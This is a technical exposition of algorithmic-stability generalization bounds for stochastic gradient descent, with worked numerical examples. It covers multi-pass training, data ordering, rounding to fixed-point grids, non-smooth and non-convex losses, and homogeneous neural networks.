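**E[F(w̄)] ≤ E[F_S(w_S)] + (DL/√n) √((n + 2T)/T)**

The theorem compares SGD with the expected minimum of the empirical risk, E[F_S(w_S)], rather than the usual benchmark, the lowest population risk F(w⋆). Since E[F_S(w_S)] is never above F(w⋆), the theorem also bounds the excess risk, and sometimes it proves more than that. For example, in the coin-flipping problem from the single-pass lower bound, with loss −zw but with a fair coin, every model has a population risk of zero. But 10,000 flips rarely come out exactly even, and the best fit to them has an expected empirical risk of about −0.008. After one tuned pass, the theorem therefore limits the population risk to about 0.0093, while the excess-risk bound alone would limit it to 0.0173.

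In return, D in the theorem is the distance from the starting point to the empirical minimizer w_S, which depends on the data and may be farther away than w⋆. Repeating the derivation with w⋆ in place of w_S avoids this. The formula stays the same, D is again the distance to w⋆, and the benchmark becomes F(w⋆).

The table shows the resulting bounds on excess risk in the running example, first with the best step size for each number of passes and then with η = 0.01 throughout.

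| Passes | Best η | Optimization error | Stability | Total | Total at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00577 | 0.0115 | 0.0058 | 0.0173 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.00316 | 0.0095 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0275 |
| 10 | 0.00069 | 0.0076 | 0.0069 | 0.0145 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0142 | 1.005 (vacuous) |

With tuned steps, the bound falls from 0.0173 towards √2 × 0.01, or about 0.0141, but never reaches the 0.01 that the classical proof guarantees after a single pass. So the theorem allows any number of passes, provided that η shrinks, but it doesn't show that a second pass helps. The totals are upper bounds, so the true risk need not fall with them.

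With the step sizes in the table, the product ηT, which limits how far SGD can travel, is 58 for one pass, 63 for two, 69 for ten and 71 for a hundred. Extra passes therefore hardly increase this distance, but they divide it into smaller steps. Most of the improvement comes from the term ηL²/2, the error due to noise, which drops from 0.0029 to almost zero.

Before the paper was published, one ICML reviewer remarked that the theorem seemed to show no benefit from running more than n steps. Another objected that people make extra passes to fit the training set better, and that steps this small might prevent that. The same reviewer suspected that the small steps were an artifact of the stability analysis, and suggested looking for a proof that works with the standard step size of order 1/√T.

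For shuffled data, the stability half of the theorem holds as it stands, but the optimization half needs a separate argument. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, supplies an optimization bound for multi-shuffle SGD on smooth convex losses, without assuming that the loss is Lipschitz. For any step size up to 1/(6β) and any number of passes, the expected optimization error of the average model is at most

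6D²/(ηT) + 51 min(η, η²nβ) σ⋆²

where D is the distance to the empirical minimizer and σ⋆² is the average squared length of the individual gradients there. With-replacement SGD has a bound of order D²/(ηT) + ησ⋆², so reshuffling is never worse in order, and it is better once η falls below about 1/(nβ). Earlier bounds of this kind needed steps that small to begin with. For β = 1 in the running example, that would mean η below roughly 0.0001, which the tuned steps in the table reach only after about 70 passes. Together with the shuffled stability bound, Liu's result gives reshuffled SGD a multi-pass guarantee of the same order, 1/√n. The constants are much too large for a table like the one above.

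### Whether a better proof could remove the growth

The upper bound on stability is tight up to a constant factor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed a convex, smooth, Lipschitz loss and two data sets for which ε is at least (L/2n)Σηₜ, which is within a factor of four of the upper bound when L = 1. The loss is curved in most directions but flat in one direction v. The gradients of the shared examples lie only in the curved directions, while the differing example moves one run along v and the other the opposite way. Since the loss has no curvature along v, nothing brings the runs back together.

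A linear loss in one dimension removes even that factor. Let the loss be −zw, with w unconstrained, and let the differing example be +1 in one data set and −1 in the other. Each use of that example increases the distance between the runs by exactly 2η, so after K shuffled passes their losses on z = 1 differ by 2ηK, which equals the upper bound for L = 1. For strongly convex losses, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound of 1/(16γn), so the order 1/(γn) is also tight.

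But these results concern the worst pair of data sets, and a procedure could be unstable on a few unusual data sets yet still have a small gap on data drawn from a distribution. *Select without Fear* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, 2023) shows that this cannot be relied on in general, by proving a lower bound on the gap itself. For any step sizes up to 1/β, there is a convex, L-Lipschitz, β-smooth problem on which the final model has an expected gap of at least (L²/2n)Σηₜ, a quarter of the upper bound.

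The fair coin again shows how this happens. Suppose SGD starts at w = 0 and w is unconstrained. A step on example z adds ηz to w, so after T steps w, averaged over SGD's random choices, is ηT times the sample mean of the flips. The empirical risk is −w times the sample mean, and its expected value is −ηT/n. The population risk is zero for every w, so the expected gap is ηT/n. With η = 0.01, the gap is 0.1 after ten passes, half of the 0.2 that the theorem allows.

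In this problem the gap does no damage, because all models are equally good on new data. To show that long training can hurt, one needs a lower bound on the excess risk. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, obtained one by bending the coin loss slightly:

f(w; z) = w²/(2ηT) + zw

Again z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The population risk is w²/(2ηT), so the best model is w = 0, where SGD starts. But the mean of z over the training set is typically about 1/√n away from zero, so SGD drifts by about η/√n per step. The curvature, 1/(ηT), is too weak to stop the drift within T steps, so the final w is of order ηT/√n and the excess risk is of order ηT/n.

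With η = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the average model has an expected excess risk of at least 0.0007 after one pass, 0.007 after ten and 0.07 after a hundred. Each bound is for a different problem, because the curvature depends on T. On any one problem, the excess risk levels off as training continues. For the ten-pass problem, it settles near 0.05, where the weak curvature balances the pull of the training set.

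A separate construction covers runs that are too short. Altogether, Zhang, Teng and Zhang show that for any η and T there is a smooth convex problem on which the excess risk is at least of order

1/(ηT) + ηT/n

This has the same dependence on ηT and n as the upper bound that follows from Hardt and colleagues for one or more passes. The two terms balance when ηT is about √n, or 100 in the running example, and the best achievable order is 1/√n. With η = 1/√T, as in the proof the reviewer hoped for, the second term is √K/√n, so the worst-case excess risk must grow with the square root of the number of passes. Any guarantee that covers all smooth convex problems therefore requires the small steps.

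The construction depends on examples whose losses have different minimizers. If one model minimizes the loss on every example, the gradients shrink as SGD approaches it, and the same authors conjecture that long training does no harm.

### Other ways of ordering the data

The stability argument tracks one differing example at a time, but Nikolakakis and colleagues average over which of the n examples differs, which is enough to bound the expected gap. If SGD uses a single example at each step, only one of the n possible swaps affects that step, so the average distance over all swaps grows by at most 2ηₜL/n. With a batch of m examples, m of the swaps affect the step, but each adds only 2ηₜL/m, so the average growth is the same. The gap is therefore at most (2L²/n)Σηₜ for step sizes below 2/β, under every schedule of examples and batches that doesn't depend on the data.

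Such schedules include both kinds of shuffling, a fixed order repeated in every pass, and full-batch gradient descent, which uses all n examples at every step. The lower bound on the gap also applies to all of them, so in the worst case over smooth convex problems, order and batch size have little effect on the gap. They can still affect the optimization error and the amount of computation. Hardt and colleagues estimate that full-batch gradient descent needs on the order of n^1.5 gradient computations to reach an excess risk of order 1/√n, while SGD needs on the order of n. The theorem does not cover schedules that pick examples by their current loss, because swapping one example could change all the later picks.

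When SGD processes examples in a fixed order, its uniform stability can be much worse than its stability averaged over the position of the differing example. Nikolakakis and colleagues consider a linear loss and step sizes that shrink during each pass and start again at η₁ in the next. If the first example differs, the two runs take their largest step on it in every pass, so ε is proportional to Kη₁, where K is the number of passes. For step sizes η₁/t within each pass and n = 10,000, averaging over all positions gives a bound about a thousand times smaller. If the step size is constant, the two bounds are equal.

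### Rounding

All of these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) studies parameters restricted to evenly spaced values, with every update rounded to one of them.

Rounding to the nearest value makes full-batch gradient descent far less uniformly stable. Take a grid spacing of 0.01, a step size of 0.01, and the loss −zw, where z is now 0 or 1. Each update is 0.01 times the fraction of ones in the training set. If 5,000 of the 10,000 examples are ones, the update is 0.005, the tie-breaking rule rounds it to zero, and the model never moves. If one more example is a one, the update rounds up to 0.01 at every step. After 100 steps, the two models are 1 apart, compared with 0.0001 in exact arithmetic, even though their training sets differ in only one example. The uniform stability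 is of order T, no matter how large n is. Near ties like this are uncommon in random data, so the generalization gap is smaller. Shin and Park show that in the worst case it grows like T/√n when examples take only two values.

SGD that rounds each update to the nearest grid value avoids the tie problem because it uses one example at a time. With one parameter, its stability remains of order T/n. With two or more, the worst case is of order ηT²/n, compared with ηT/n in exact arithmetic. The extra factor of T is expected when the expansion lemma fails, because once the two runs differ, rounding can push them further apart even on the examples they share.

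## Stability proofs when the loss is convex but not smooth

The expansion lemma requires a smooth loss, but several standard losses have kinks. One is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), which support vector machines use to classify an input x with label y = ±1. Another is the absolute loss |w|. As the opening section showed, a step on this loss with η = 0.01 sends 0.001 and −0.001 to −0.009 and 0.009. The slope differs by 2 between any two points on opposite sides of zero, however close they are, so no finite β satisfies the lemma's smoothness condition.

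The next step on |w| brings the models back to 0.002 apart, because it sends −0.009 to 0.001 and 0.009 to −0.001. With one parameter, steps on shared examples cannot keep pushing the models apart. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so such a step can only move the models towards each other, by at most 2ηL in total. They may pass each other, but they end up no further apart than the larger of their old distance and 2ηL. The first use of the differing example can already separate them by 2ηL, so the smooth bound of 2ηLK after K shuffled passes still holds with one parameter, but it fails with many.

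### A recurrence for the squared distance

Bassily and colleagues track the same distance δₜ between two runs as in the smooth proof. Let gₜ and g′ₜ be the subgradients that the two runs use at step t.

1. Expand the squared distance after one step. Projection can only reduce it, so

   δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² − 2η ⟨gₜ − g′ₜ, wₜ − w′ₜ⟩ + η² ‖gₜ − g′ₜ‖²

2. If both runs use a shared example, the inner product is not negative. To see this, write the convexity inequality f(v) ≥ f(u) + ⟨g, v − u⟩ once from each model and add the two. This property, called monotonicity, replaces co-coercivity, and it holds at kinks. Each subgradient has length at most L, so

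   δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² + 4η²L²

3. If the runs use the differing example, the inner product can be as low as −2Lδₜ, which adds another 4ηLδₜ to the right side.

4. Let δ be the largest distance during the run and m the number of times SGD uses the differing example. Adding up all T steps gives δ² ≤ 4η²L²T + 4ηLmδ. Completing the square turns this into

   **δ ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLm**

On average m is T/n, so the expected distance is at most 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n, and multiplying by L gives the uniform stability bound. The second term is twice the bound for smooth losses. The first term appears because the loss is not smooth. It grows with √T instead of T because each shared step adds a fixed amount to the squared distance, but it does not depend on n, so more data does not reduce it.

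Bassily and colleagues work this out for three versions of gradient descent. Their bounds on the distance, for L = 1 and a region of radius 1, are:

| Version | Upper bound for a single run | Upper bound in expectation | Order of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 4η√T + 4ηT/n | the same | η√T + ηT/n |
| SGD with replacement | 4η√T + 4ηT/n, with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/2) | 4η√T · min(1, T/n) + 4ηT/n | η√T · min(1, T/n) + ηT/n |
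| SGD in a fixed order | 2η√T + 4ηT/n | 2η√T · min(1, T/n) + 4ηT/n | η√T · min(1, T/n) + ηT/n |

The factor min(1, T/n) bounds the probability that SGD has used the differing example. Full-batch gradient descent uses that example at the first step, so its bound lacks this factor. For fixed-order SGD, the expectation is over a random choice of the order, while the single-run bound holds for any order. Vansover-Hager and colleagues note that the single-run bound also extends to SGD that reshuffles before every pass.

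### Why the √T term stays

The worst cases in the last column come from one construction, which needs at least min(T, 1/η²) parameters. In the running example (n = 10,000, L = D = 1, η = 0.01), one pass needs 10,000 of them. Every shared example has the loss

max(0, w₁ − ν, w₂ − ν, …, w_d − ν)

where ν is a tiny positive number and d is the number of parameters. Both runs start at zero. There the loss is flat, so a run that sees only shared examples never moves.

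The other data set has one different example, with loss −(w₁ + … + w_d)/C for some huge C. The first time SGD uses it, every parameter rises by η/C, which is barely more than ν. All 10,000 entries w₁ − ν, …, w_d − ν are then tied for the maximum, slightly above zero. At a tie, the slope along any one of the tied parameters is a valid subgradient, and the construction picks the first. That step lowers w₁ by 0.01, the next lowers w₂ by 0.01, and so on. The steps are at right angles to each other, so after m steps the run is about 0.01√m away from the other run, which is still at zero. After 10,000 steps the distance is about 1. Averaging the models along the way reduces this distance only by a constant factor.

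Models that are far apart can still have similar losses, as these two do on the examples in the two data sets. But uniform stability must hold for every possible test example. A test example with loss −(w₁ + … + w_d)/√d has L = 1, and its loss differs between the two models by 1, the full distance between them. So in high dimension, no general bound on argument stability or uniform stability can be better than order η√T.

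The construction works only if SGD starts at exactly the bad point and makes an unlucky choice among tied subgradients. Bassily and colleagues point out that a random starting point would avoid this problem, and they leave open whether a lower bound can hold under such randomness. Like the worst cases for smooth losses, the construction concerns a single pair of data sets, not typical data. Vansover-Hager and colleagues settled part of this by proving that from the end of the second pass the η√T term can appear in the population risk itself, as a later section describes.

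### Ten thousand passes

With constant step size η, the K-pass theorem of Bassily and colleagues bounds the expected generalization gap by 4L²η(√(Kn) + K). The √(Kn) term, which comes from the kinks in the loss, is the larger one until K reaches n. For L = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the bound after one pass is 4.04, which is vacuous. The single-pass proof guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01 in the same setting, if SGD starts within distance 1 of a minimizer. The stability argument is the same for every pass, so it can't explain why the first pass generalizes well.

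Smaller steps help, if there are enough of them. Adding the optimization error under with-replacement sampling gives an excess risk of at most

D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + 4L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n

The table shows this bound at the best η for each number of passes, next to the tuned bound for smooth losses.

| Passes | Best η | Bound, kinks allowed | Bound, smooth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00035 | 0.284 | 0.0173 |
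| 10 | 0.000062 | 0.162 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | 0.000011 | 0.094 | 0.0142 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000017 | 0.058 | 0.0141 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.040 | 0.0141 |

The last row follows the recommendation of Bassily and colleagues to take T = n² steps of size D/(4L√(Tn)), which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ here. The optimization error contributes 0.02 of the 0.04, and the two stability terms contribute 0.01 each. This bound has the right order, 1/√n, but it requires 100 million steps and is four times as large as the bound the classical proof gives after 10,000. For fixed-order SGD, Bassily and colleagues prove an excess risk of at most 8LD/√n, or 0.08, after n passes with suitable step sizes. The data never need to be shuffled, because the examples are already independent draws.

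The n² comes from two demands that pull against each other. To get the optimization error down to 0.02, the step sizes must add up to at least 25, or SGD may not travel far enough. To get the kink term down to 0.01, the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes must be at most 0.0025. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σηₜ ≤ √T · √(Σηₜ²)

so √T must be at least 25/0.0025 = 10,000, and T at least 100 million. Decreasing or otherwise varying the steps can't get around this, because the inequality holds for any schedule. For general n, Bassily and colleagues show in the same way that any schedule for which this bound is of order 1/√n needs at least order n² steps.

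Adding a strongly convex penalty doesn't avoid the need for order n² steps either, though it kept the smooth bound under control for any number of passes. The exact minimizer of the penalized empirical risk is stable even when the loss is not smooth, but SGD has to get close enough to it to share its stability. With the penalty weight of order L/(D√n) from the previous section, SGD ends up within order D√(n/T) of the minimizer, ignoring logarithms. For this distance to fall to D/√n, T must again be of order n².

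Bassily and colleagues also used their stability bound to show that SGD with Gaussian noise added to each gradient reaches, in n² steps, the best excess risk possible under differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the probability of any outcome. Menart and Nikolov (2025) report in *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* that later algorithms cut this to order n^1.5 gradient computations, or n²/√d with d parameters if that is smaller. Their own lower bounds show that methods that access gradients only through a privacy-preserving intermediary need some extra running time.

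### Milder kinks and rounded corners

Between a smooth loss and a kink lie losses whose slope changes quickly but never jumps. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cover the whole range with a condition called Hölder continuity:

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β ‖u − v‖^α

Hölder continuity of the subgradient with exponent α is the same as smoothness when α = 1, and it only limits the size of the subgradient's jumps when α = 0. The hinge loss raised to the power q, for q between 1 and 2, has α = q − 1. Lei and Ying measure stability on average over random data sets instead of in the worst case, and they independently arrive at n² steps for the ordinary hinge loss.

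For α below 1, each step can add a term of order η^(2/(1−α)) to the squared distance between the models. If two gradients differ a lot, the models must be well apart, and the inner product in step 1 then pulls them together by more than the last term pushes them apart. Only models that are already close can move further apart, and only slightly. With η = 0.01, a true kink (α = 0) can add order 0.0001 to the squared distance per step, while α = 1/2 allows only order 0.00000001. Over 10,000 steps, the resulting distances are of order 1 and 0.01, respectively.

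To reach an excess risk of order 1/√n, SGD needs on the order of n^((2−α)/(1+α)) steps when α is below 1/2, and on the order of n steps when α is at least 1/2. Leaving out constants, α = 1/4 requires about 400,000 steps on 10,000 examples, or 40 passes, while the hinge loss to the power 1.5, which has α = 1/2, requires only one pass. If some model has zero loss on every example, the excess risk for α = 1/2 improves to order n^(−3/4) after n^(4/3) steps. Their theorem gives no such improvement for a loss with a true kink (α = 0).

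One can also remove the kink by replacing |w| with 100w² + 0.0025 for w between −0.005 and 0.005. The new loss is at most 0.0025 above the old one, and it is smooth with β = 200, as the expansion lemma requires at η = 0.01. A gradient step of that size now just swaps the points 0.001 and −0.001. Every convex L-Lipschitz loss has a similar approximation, the Moreau envelope, which is β-smooth, stays within L²/(2β) of the original, and has gradients no longer than L.

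The smooth theory applies again if SGD is run on the envelope. With the tuned step size for one pass, 0.00577, the lemma allows β up to 346, so the excess risk on the original loss is at most about 0.0173 + 0.0014, or 0.019. Each gradient of the envelope takes more computation because it requires solving a small minimization problem for one example, though for the hinge loss there is a simple formula. The n² steps therefore come from taking plain subgradient steps at the kinks, and a learner can avoid them by smoothing the loss first.

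### When rounding acts like a kink

The expansion lemma can fail when parameters are rounded to a grid, even if the loss is smooth. The previous section gave Shin and Park's resulting rates for rounding to the nearest grid value. Their construction for SGD resembles the one for kinks but needs only two parameters.

With a grid spacing of 0.01, η = 0.01 and L = 1, the update on every shared example rounds to zero at the starting point, so a run without the differing example never moves. The differing example pushes the second parameter down by one grid step. The shared loss has a slightly different slope there, and the update to the first parameter becomes a little more than 0.005, which rounds up to 0.01. The first parameter then moves by 0.01 in the same direction at every shared step. The runs are about 1 apart after 100 such steps, while the kink construction takes 10,000. The distance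 after m shared steps grows like m here because the steps line up, but like √m in the kink construction because its steps are at right angles. The loss has β of about 160, so in exact arithmetic no shared step could have pushed the runs apart.

Stochastic rounding is gentler. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. This solves the tie problem of full-batch gradient descent: with one parameter, swapping one of 10,000 examples changes the exact update by at most 0.000002, so the two runs round differently with a probability of at most 0.0002 per step, where before a tie could separate them at every step. For SGD with stochastic rounding to a grid of spacing Δ, Shin and Park bound the expected distance by

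8ηLT/n + min(1, T/n) · √(2ΔηLT√d)

As in the kink bound, the squared distance grows by a fixed amount per step, but here that amount depends on the number of parameters d. For one pass in the running example with d = 10,000, the second term is 14 on a grid of 0.01, which makes the bound vacuous. On a grid of 10⁻⁷, roughly the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, the term is 0.045.

Some dependence on d is unavoidable in general, because Shin and Park construct a smooth convex problem on which the generalization gap after a single step grows with d^(1/4) if the grid is coarse enough. Without rounding, the gap has a bound that doesn't involve d. If the loss is a sum of separate functions, one for each parameter, stochastic rounding is nonexpansive on average, and the bound for SGD grows like T instead of T^(3/2).

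These theorems assume exact gradients and an evenly spaced grid, but the spacing of floating-point numbers varies with their size. Low-precision training also often updates a high-precision copy of the parameters instead of the low-precision ones, a case that Shin and Park's analysis does not cover.

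## Stability proofs when the loss is not convex

The loss of a neural network is usually not convex, and then the expansion lemma fails. Take the loss −w²/2 near w = 0, the top of a hill. A gradient step multiplies w by 1 + η, so two runs at different points near the top move further apart at every step, even on an example they share. Smoothness still limits how fast. By the triangle inequality,

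‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + η‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ) ‖u − v‖

and the hill reaches this limit exactly. In the convex proofs, each use of the differing example added a little distance. Here every other step can multiply that distance too. With η = 0.01 and L = β = 1, one use of the differing example can separate the runs by 0.02, and about 400 shared steps can stretch that to 1.

Hardt and colleagues still obtained a useful bound by further assuming that the loss always lies between 0 and 1, and that the step size never increases and is at most c/t at step t, for some constant c.

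### The first encounter

The two runs are identical until SGD first uses the differing example, which is unlikely to happen early. The chance that SGD uses it within the first t₀ steps is t₀/n for shuffled data and at most t₀/n for sampling with replacement. With 50,000 examples, the chance is at most 6% for the first 3,000 steps. By the time the runs separate, the step sizes have usually become small.

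The first-encounter lemma turns this into a bound. For any t₀ from 0 to n, and any nonnegative L-Lipschitz loss,

ε ≤ (t₀/n) · (largest possible loss) + L · E[final distance, given that the runs are identical after t₀ steps]

The first term covers the runs that use the differing example within the first t₀ steps. For these runs, the proof assumes that the losses differ as much as possible. The second term covers all the other runs. Since t₀ appears only in the analysis, the prover can pick the value that gives the smallest bound.

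### The bound for shrinking steps

The rest of the proof is the growth recursion with a multiplying factor. It is simplest for sampling with replacement.

1. Suppose the runs are identical after t₀ steps, and let Δₜ be their expected distance just before a later step t. A shared example multiplies the distance by at most 1 + βc/t. The differing example comes up with probability 1/n and adds at most 2cL/t. Hence

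   Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + βc/t) Δₜ + 2cL/(tn)

2. All later steps magnify the distance added at step t. The product of their factors is at most exp(βc(1/(t+1) + … + 1/T)), and the sum in the exponent is at most log(T/t), so the magnification is at most (T/t)^(βc).

3. Adding up the contributions of all steps after t₀ gives a final distance of at most (2L/(βn)) (T/t₀)^(βc).

4. By the first-encounter lemma, with losses of at most 1,

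   ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(βn)) (T/t₀)^(βc)

5. The best choice is t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)), which yields

   **ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)) / n**

Hardt and colleagues' bound has n − 1 in place of n. The bound is of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n, so it goes to zero as n grows, provided T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/(βc)). The number of passes can therefore grow with n.

With 100 passes over 50,000 examples (5 million steps) and L = β = 1, the best t₀ for c = 1 is 3,162. Runs that use the differing example by step t₀ and runs that do not each contribute 0.063, so the bound is about 0.13. For c = 5, the formula gives 13.5 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The best t₀ is then about 561,000, which is more than the number of examples, so the lemma no longer applies either.

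Weight decay, which multiplies the parameters by 1 − ημ at each step, replaces β with β − μ in the growth factor. With c = 1, a very strong decay of μ = 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.13 to 0.016, while μ = 0.01 lowers it only to 0.12.

### Why such steps are impractical

With c = 1, all 5 million step sizes add up to about 16. The first pass contributes 11.4 of that and the other 99 passes contribute 4.6. The last pass adds 0.01, the same as a single step at η = 0.01. With that constant step size, SGD reaches 16 after 1,600 steps, about 3% of one pass.

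This matters most in directions where the loss curves gently. If the curvature in some direction is 0.01, the 100 passes take SGD only about 15% of the way to the minimum. Raising c doesn't help, because c multiplies β in the exponent, so the exponent rises too. If β is 100, keeping the exponent at 1/2 requires c = 0.01, and the step sizes then add up to only 0.16.

The proof depends on step sizes that shrink like 1/t. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the growth factors multiply to roughly exp(βΣηₜ), which is a power of T only if the step sizes add up to order log T. When they trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 image data set, steps of order 1/√t gave faster training and better test accuracy than steps of order 1/t. Hardt and colleagues' non-convex theorem does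 not cover the constant step sizes they used in their own CIFAR-10 experiments.

### How tight the bound is

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Stability of SGD* also supplied lower bounds for convex losses, tried to sharpen the theorem. Write a for βc. For shuffled data and T > n, they state the upper bound

ε ≤ 2L² T^a / n^(1+a)

For sampling with replacement, their bound is 8 log n times as large. They also prove a lower bound of T^a/(6n^(1+a)) for a < 0.1, using a loss with a maximum along one direction. The shared examples act at right angles to that direction, and only the differing example pushes a run away from the maximum. Zhang and colleagues call this a restrictive corner case.

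The proof of the upper bound contains an error. It averages over the step t at which SGD first uses the differing example, and it bounds the expected final distance in each case by (2L/n)(T/t)^a. That bound holds for runs that have not used the example by step t, most of which won't use it at the next step either. A run that does use it at step t can immediately move 2cL/t away from the run on the other dataset. For t = 1, c = 0.1, L = 1 and n = 50,000, this distance is 0.2, while 2L/n is 0.00004. The proof for sampling with replacement has the same error.

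A one-parameter example shows that the stated bound is too small. Let the loss on every shared example be a smooth function equal to 1 − w²/2 for w between −1 and 1 and levelling off to 0 at w = ±2. The loss on the differing example is a smooth ramp between w = −1 and w = 1, falling from 1 to 0 in one data set and rising from 0 to 1 in the other. Every loss lies between 0 and 1, and L = β = 1. Both runs start at the maximum of the shared loss, w = 0, and stay there until the differing example moves them in opposite directions.

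For c = 0.1 and 100 shuffled passes over 50,000 examples, the expected difference in loss on the rising ramp is about 0.00015. The bound of Zhang and colleagues is 0.00006, and the older theorem gives 0.00021. For c = 1, the difference is at least 0.115, close to the older theorem's 0.13. The older theorem is therefore nearly exact here, and a much better bound would need assumptions beyond smoothness and bounded losses and gradients.

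### Constant steps

With constant steps, the growth factors multiply to an exponential in T. Zhang and colleagues show that this can really happen. They construct a smooth non-convex problem with

ε ≥ exp(aT/2)/n²

where a is now roughly ηβ. For ηβ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, this is about 10⁹⁸ just after the first pass. Such a number is possible only because their hill is a quadratic with no bottom, so its gradients and losses are unbounded.

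On the bounded hill above, ε cannot exceed 1, but with η = 0.01 it is already at least 0.99 after one shuffled pass over 50,000 examples. The first use of the differing example moves the two runs to 0.01 and −0.01. After 463 shared steps, they are on opposite sides of the top, each at least 1 away from it. For a smooth convex loss with the same L, β and η, ε is at most 0.02 after one pass.

Sampling the differing example for the first time late in training gives little protection here, because the steps are still large by then. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explaining generalization in deep learning requires further conditions on the loss or the data. In Hardt and colleagues' experiments, networks drifted apart much more slowly than in this worst case, as a later section describes.

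### An example where more data does not help

Stability can fail even when the generalization gap is almost zero. Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu (2022) show this in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, with one parameter w between 0 and 4 and a starting point drawn uniformly from that range. Each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the losses are:

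- example 1: (w − 1)², a single valley at w = 1
- example 0: the smaller of (w − 1)² and 1/2 + (w − 3)²/2, which has one valley at w = 1 and a shallower one at w = 3

The step size is 1/3. If all n training examples are 0, SGD stays on the side of w = 2 where it starts, so it ends at w = 1 half the time and at w = 3 half the time. Its expected loss on an example with value 1 is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If one of the training examples is instead a 1, a single step on that example moves any w between 0 and 4 to a point between 2/3 and 2, and later steps keep it left of w = 2. SGD then ends at w = 1, where the loss on that example is 0.

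So ε approaches 2 with enough steps, however large n is. With shuffled data, two passes are enough for all but tiny n. But a randomly sampled training set is all zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Almost every training set contains many ones, so SGD ends at w = 1, and both the empirical and the population risk are close to zero.

Park and colleagues prove a different kind of bound that goes to zero with n in this example. It covers SGD with a constant step size on losses made of P strongly convex, smooth pieces. Within a piece, each step brings all starting points closer together, so the last O(log n) steps almost completely determine the current model. The number of sequences of examples and pieces that those steps could have gone through is limited and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The resulting bound on the gap is O(√(log n · log(nP)/n)), no matter how many more steps SGD takes.

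### Full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent uses the differing example from step 1, so in every run that example can separate the two parameter vectors immediately, though by at most 2ηL/n. With η = 0.01 and L = β = 1, the distance between them after T steps can be as large as (2/n)(1.01ᵀ − 1). For n = 50,000, this bound exceeds 1 after 1,018 steps, and ten times as much data delays that by about 231 steps.

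With steps of c/t, the growth recursion gives the same bound on the expected distance for SGD and full-batch gradient descent. For c = L = β = 1, n = 50,000 and 5 million steps, the bound is 2T/n = 200, which is vacuous. For SGD, nearly all of this bound comes from the few runs that sample the differing example early. Since losses can differ by at most 1, the first-encounter lemma can replace the huge distances in those runs with the small term t₀/n. In full-batch gradient descent, every run has the same distance, so there are no rare runs with large distances to handle separately.

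Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for full-batch gradient descent on non-convex losses. In *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017), Zachary Charles and Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave a simple non-convex example where SGD is stable but the uniform stability of full-batch gradient descent with step size 1 does not improve with n. They left open whether SGD has this advantage in general. The two-valley example shows that it does not with constant steps.

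Comparing the methods by number of steps is unfair to full-batch gradient descent, which takes only 100 steps in 100 passes. With η = 0.01, the distance after 100 passes over 50,000 examples is at most 0.00007, but the model has also had little chance to learn.

### Homogeneous networks

Researchers have found several ways to avoid step sizes that shrink as 1/t. Some add noise to every update, and some measure generalization by gradients instead of losses. Others assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. Ma and colleagues use homogeneity, a property of many neural networks.

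A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number s multiplies its output by s^H. For example, doubling every weight of a three-layer network with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) and no bias terms multiplies the output by 8. A deeper network of this kind is also 3-homogeneous if all but three of its layers divide their weights by the norm of those weights.

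In a two-class problem, only the sign of the output Φ matters, so scaling the weights never changes a prediction. Ma and colleagues therefore measure both risks after rescaling the weights to length 1. Their main loss is max(0, −yΦ), where y = ±1 is the label. A step of size η on the weights w changes their direction as much as a step of size

η̃ = η ‖w‖^(H−2)

would on the unit sphere. SGD can reduce this loss just by shrinking the weights, so ‖w‖ falls during training. If ‖w‖ falls like 1/√t and H = 3, steps of order 1/√t on the weights amount to steps of order 1/t in direction, and the first-encounter argument applies to the direction.

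The theorem covers SGD with replacement, any H above 2 and any number of passes. It assumes that:

- the labels are noisy, so even the best direction has a positive population risk σ²
- the empirical risk on the sphere never falls below σ²/2
- the loss on the sphere is bounded and L-Lipschitz, and its gradient stays within γ of the gradient of a β-smooth function

Under these conditions, there are schedules with an expected step size of at least order t^((H−4)/2) for which the gap on the sphere is at most

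(Lm₂)^(1/(m₁+1)) · (1 + 1/m₁) · T^(m₁/(m₁+1)) / n

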